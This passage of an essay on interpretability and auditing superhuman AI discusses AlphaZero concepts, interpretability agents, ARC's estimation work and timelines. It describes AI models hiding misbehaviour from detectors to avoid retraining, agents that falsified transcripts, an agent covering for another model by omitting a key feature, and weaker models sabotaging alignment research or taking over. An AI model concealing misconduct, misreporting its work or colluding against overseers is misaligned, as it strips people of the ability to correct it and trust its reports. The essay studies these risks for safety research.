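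The grandmasters' comments make the result more convincing. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop past its natural square to provoke a pawn move, which weakened the opponent's position enough to make a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. One grandmaster had chosen the natural square, but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the analysis. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards, without anyone having to name the concept or define it in words.

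So people can sometimes learn a concept they have no name for. But the researchers had already removed the concepts that their AI learner couldn't pick up, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

The study also supports the assumption about directions. Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that people already know. The directions it found classified new examples correctly 95% to 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 90% to 92% for strategic themes, but only 73% to 77% for concepts from another chess program, Stockfish. Strengthening a theme's direction made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use that direction. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed concepts stored in more complicated ways, and a search for directions can't show how many of those there are.

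Chess is an unusually favourable case. Players and engines can analyse a position until they are fairly sure which move is best, and everyone knows that AlphaZero's goal is to win. An auditor of a superhuman language model might be trying to find out what its goal is, without known correct answers to questions such as whether its economic plan would be good for people. Learning to predict the model's choices, as the grandmasters did, wouldn't show whether those choices were safe. Some of the world's best players also needed considerable time to study a few concepts each, while a large language model may have millions.

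### Models that resist being read

AlphaZero also had no reason to hide anything. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, explains in *Returning to ARC* why a future model might. If developers penalise the bad behaviour they notice, they may get a model that still misbehaves but tries harder to avoid the penalty. Such a model would benefit from keeping the problem undetected, because developers would retrain it if they found out.

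The evidence that this would extend to a model's internals is indirect. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts in 2026, but a model can't normally edit its activations the way it edits a file. Claude Sonnet 4.5's silent arithmetic showed that a model has some control over its activations, but the model wasn't trying to conceal anything in that test. Training against a detector could also make a model harder to read, even if the model didn't intend it.

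Researchers will probably notice that their tools are working badly if a model has concepts that people have no names for or that aren't represented as directions, but the tools may seem to be working well if the model is evading them.

### Letting AI agents do the interpreting

If people can't read a model's concepts, or there are too many to read, AI systems might read them instead. Goodfire's researchers already use agents to describe neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, describes agents that choose among probes, autoencoders, circuit discovery and other tools to answer a question about a model.

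Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested how well an agent could explain circuits that people had already studied. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit and let it design experiments to work out what each part did. It averaged about 14 tool calls per part. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones on six tasks, but the researchers found several reasons to distrust this result.

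The agent might have remembered or guessed some of the answers, since Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one published finding and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one go did about as well. The published answers weren't always right. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test of 150 texts, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

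Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, set ten AI agents a narrower task. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, an agent had to find the best feature among the 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own test texts and see which features they activated. The researchers compared its choice with a feature chosen by experts:

| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
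|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall, including how strongly the feature activates | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents often misread their own measurements. Their steering scores were poor partly because the design let them see only what activated a feature, not what happened when they turned it up. Anthropic's work on the two "green" features had already shown that what activates a feature is a bad guide to the effect of steering with it. Agents based on generally stronger models tended to score higher, so newer models will probably do better.

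But better agents may not need today's white-box tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that tools such as activation oracles have not given interpretability agents a clear advantage. Similarly, the auditor in AuditBench did best with black-box tools.

Checking the agents' work is a harder problem. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI evaluator that examines the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the written paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. It would be useful for catching careless work, including work by other agents. But the evaluator was still measured against human judgment, and people may not be able to provide that standard for a superhuman model. Christiano worries that they may be unable to tell whether an AI assistant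 has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

People can test an agent's claims without trusting it. If it describes a feature, they can check whether the feature is active when the description predicts, then alter the feature and see what happens. Haklay and colleagues propose a similar test that doesn't need published answers. It checks whether parts of a network described as having the same function can replace each other. Such tests are much less effective at catching omissions. An agent protecting another model could describe 10,000 features accurately and leave out the one that mattered. To catch the omission, people would have to require an explanation that accounts for all of the model's behaviour, which no existing method provides.

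### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center is looking for explanations that a computer could use even if no person understood them. In its *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks published in January 2026, an explanation of a model is an estimate of how well the model performs, derived from its structure rather than from running it on examples.

One of the networks has ten parameters and finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is simply the smaller one. ARC's researchers worked out how it does this and built a perfect version by hand. After reading the numbers x₁ and x₂, its two neurons contain

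a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network chooses x₁ if a is larger and x₂ if b is larger. Given 3 and 1, it gets a = 0 and b = 2 and correctly chooses the 1. The formulas show, without any testing, that it is right for every pair of different numbers. In the trained network, two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The researchers used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

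Fully understanding a network soon becomes much harder as it grows. In January, the largest network that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also worked hard on one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers could roughly describe what five of its 16 neurons do, but most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach. Language models can easily find the second-largest number, so ARC regards understanding these small networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

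ARC therefore wants an algorithm to produce the explanations, and is starting with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) predicts the average output of a network with random weights on random inputs.

The simplest version has one neuron. If its input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from random inputs would take about 340,000 of them to get a typical error of 0.001. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers stop following a perfect bell curve and become related to one another. The algorithm tracks these departures with additional statistics, which it updates from layer to layer.

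On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger when estimating the probability of rarer events. That could be valuable for safety, because ordinary tests easily miss rare failures.

The method is less accurate on deeper networks. The researchers conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K is the level of detail in the statistics. With K = 3, making a network eight times deeper would make that limit 512 (8³) times higher.

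The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026. ARC hopes to adapt a successful method to each step of training. When it announced the contest, ARC still had difficulty with even tiny trained networks.

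If it worked, ARC's approach would avoid the problem of concepts without names, and it wouldn't assume that concepts are directions. It would also be harder for a model to evade, since an accurate estimate of how often the model causes harm would include harm from mechanisms nobody had identified. But people would still have to specify what to estimate. That is easy when the task is finding the second-largest number, but nobody has a formula for undermining human control, or for the range of situations a model will meet in real use.

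Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, for example through training. He thinks the second bet is less than 50% likely to be right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

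Christiano thinks this is worth trying because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before then. By this he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. One commenter found this estimate too optimistic and doubted that there were any established techniques to scale up. Christiano also expects to find out fairly soon if ARC is wrong, with a significant chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months.

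### What carries over from present work

Most interpretability researchers study current models, but much of what they gain doesn't depend on a particular model. Software for recording and altering activations can be adapted to new models, and researchers keep the skills they learn. Teams inside companies also gain access that outsiders lack. METR, for example, couldn't run the main model in its investigation. Nanda told Wiblin that he wants DeepMind's safety team to tell decision makers when an alarming demonstration isn't really alarming, so that they will believe the team when one is. That credibility takes time to build and could be valuable in an emergency.

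Researchers also learn how their methods can mislead them. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome as well. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit may have added a much stronger signal for Rome rather than replacing the old fact, which would explain why a model edited this way might say that Barack Obama was born in Rome if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower first. Someone who removes dangerous knowledge from a future model should likewise check whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

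Findings about a particular model are less likely to last. The direction that represents deception in one model generally won't be the same list of numbers in the next, so developers have to find it again. Wiblin pointed out that a new model might also deceive in a different way, with a different internal signature. Some findings generalise, such as the toxic persona features, which had close counterparts in four other models. But those were all language models trained on human text, and more capable models might not be.

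How much carries over therefore depends partly on when superhuman systems arrive. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

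A project that starts in December 2026 and takes 18 months, Lindsey's maximum horizon, would finish in June 2028. On Erdil's estimate, it would have at least an 80% chance of finishing before such an explosion. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would leave time only for methods that already work or nearly do. Gao's programme of full understanding probably needs many years, unless AI speeds up the research enormously.

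Short timelines also make it more likely that the first superhuman systems will resemble current ones, which would help probes and steering work on them. Christiano expects the changes between now and then to be no larger than those of the past ten years, and possibly smaller. If superhuman AI is decades away, researchers will have more time to reach a full understanding of models, but the models they study now are less likely to resemble the superhuman ones. The methods could fail even on a model with a very similar design, because greater capability alone could give it unfamiliar concepts or let it evade its auditors.

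Near-term work might still help even if its methods fail on models more capable than people. Developers may use somewhat weaker models to do much of the research on aligning superhuman ones, so catching those weaker models when they cheat or sabotage the work would be valuable. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment". But Christiano expects that period to be chaotic, when people will be short of time and AI systems may produce conceptual research designed to look good in the short term. He doesn't think developers should count on those systems to solve a problem that people haven't prepared for.

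Christiano's own figures also support a good deal of near-term work. A 20–30% chance that existing methods break down leaves a 70–80% chance that they could in principle last until AI is broadly superhuman. He considers it fairly likely that the methods could last that long and AI would still take over because developers didn't apply them well enough. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.
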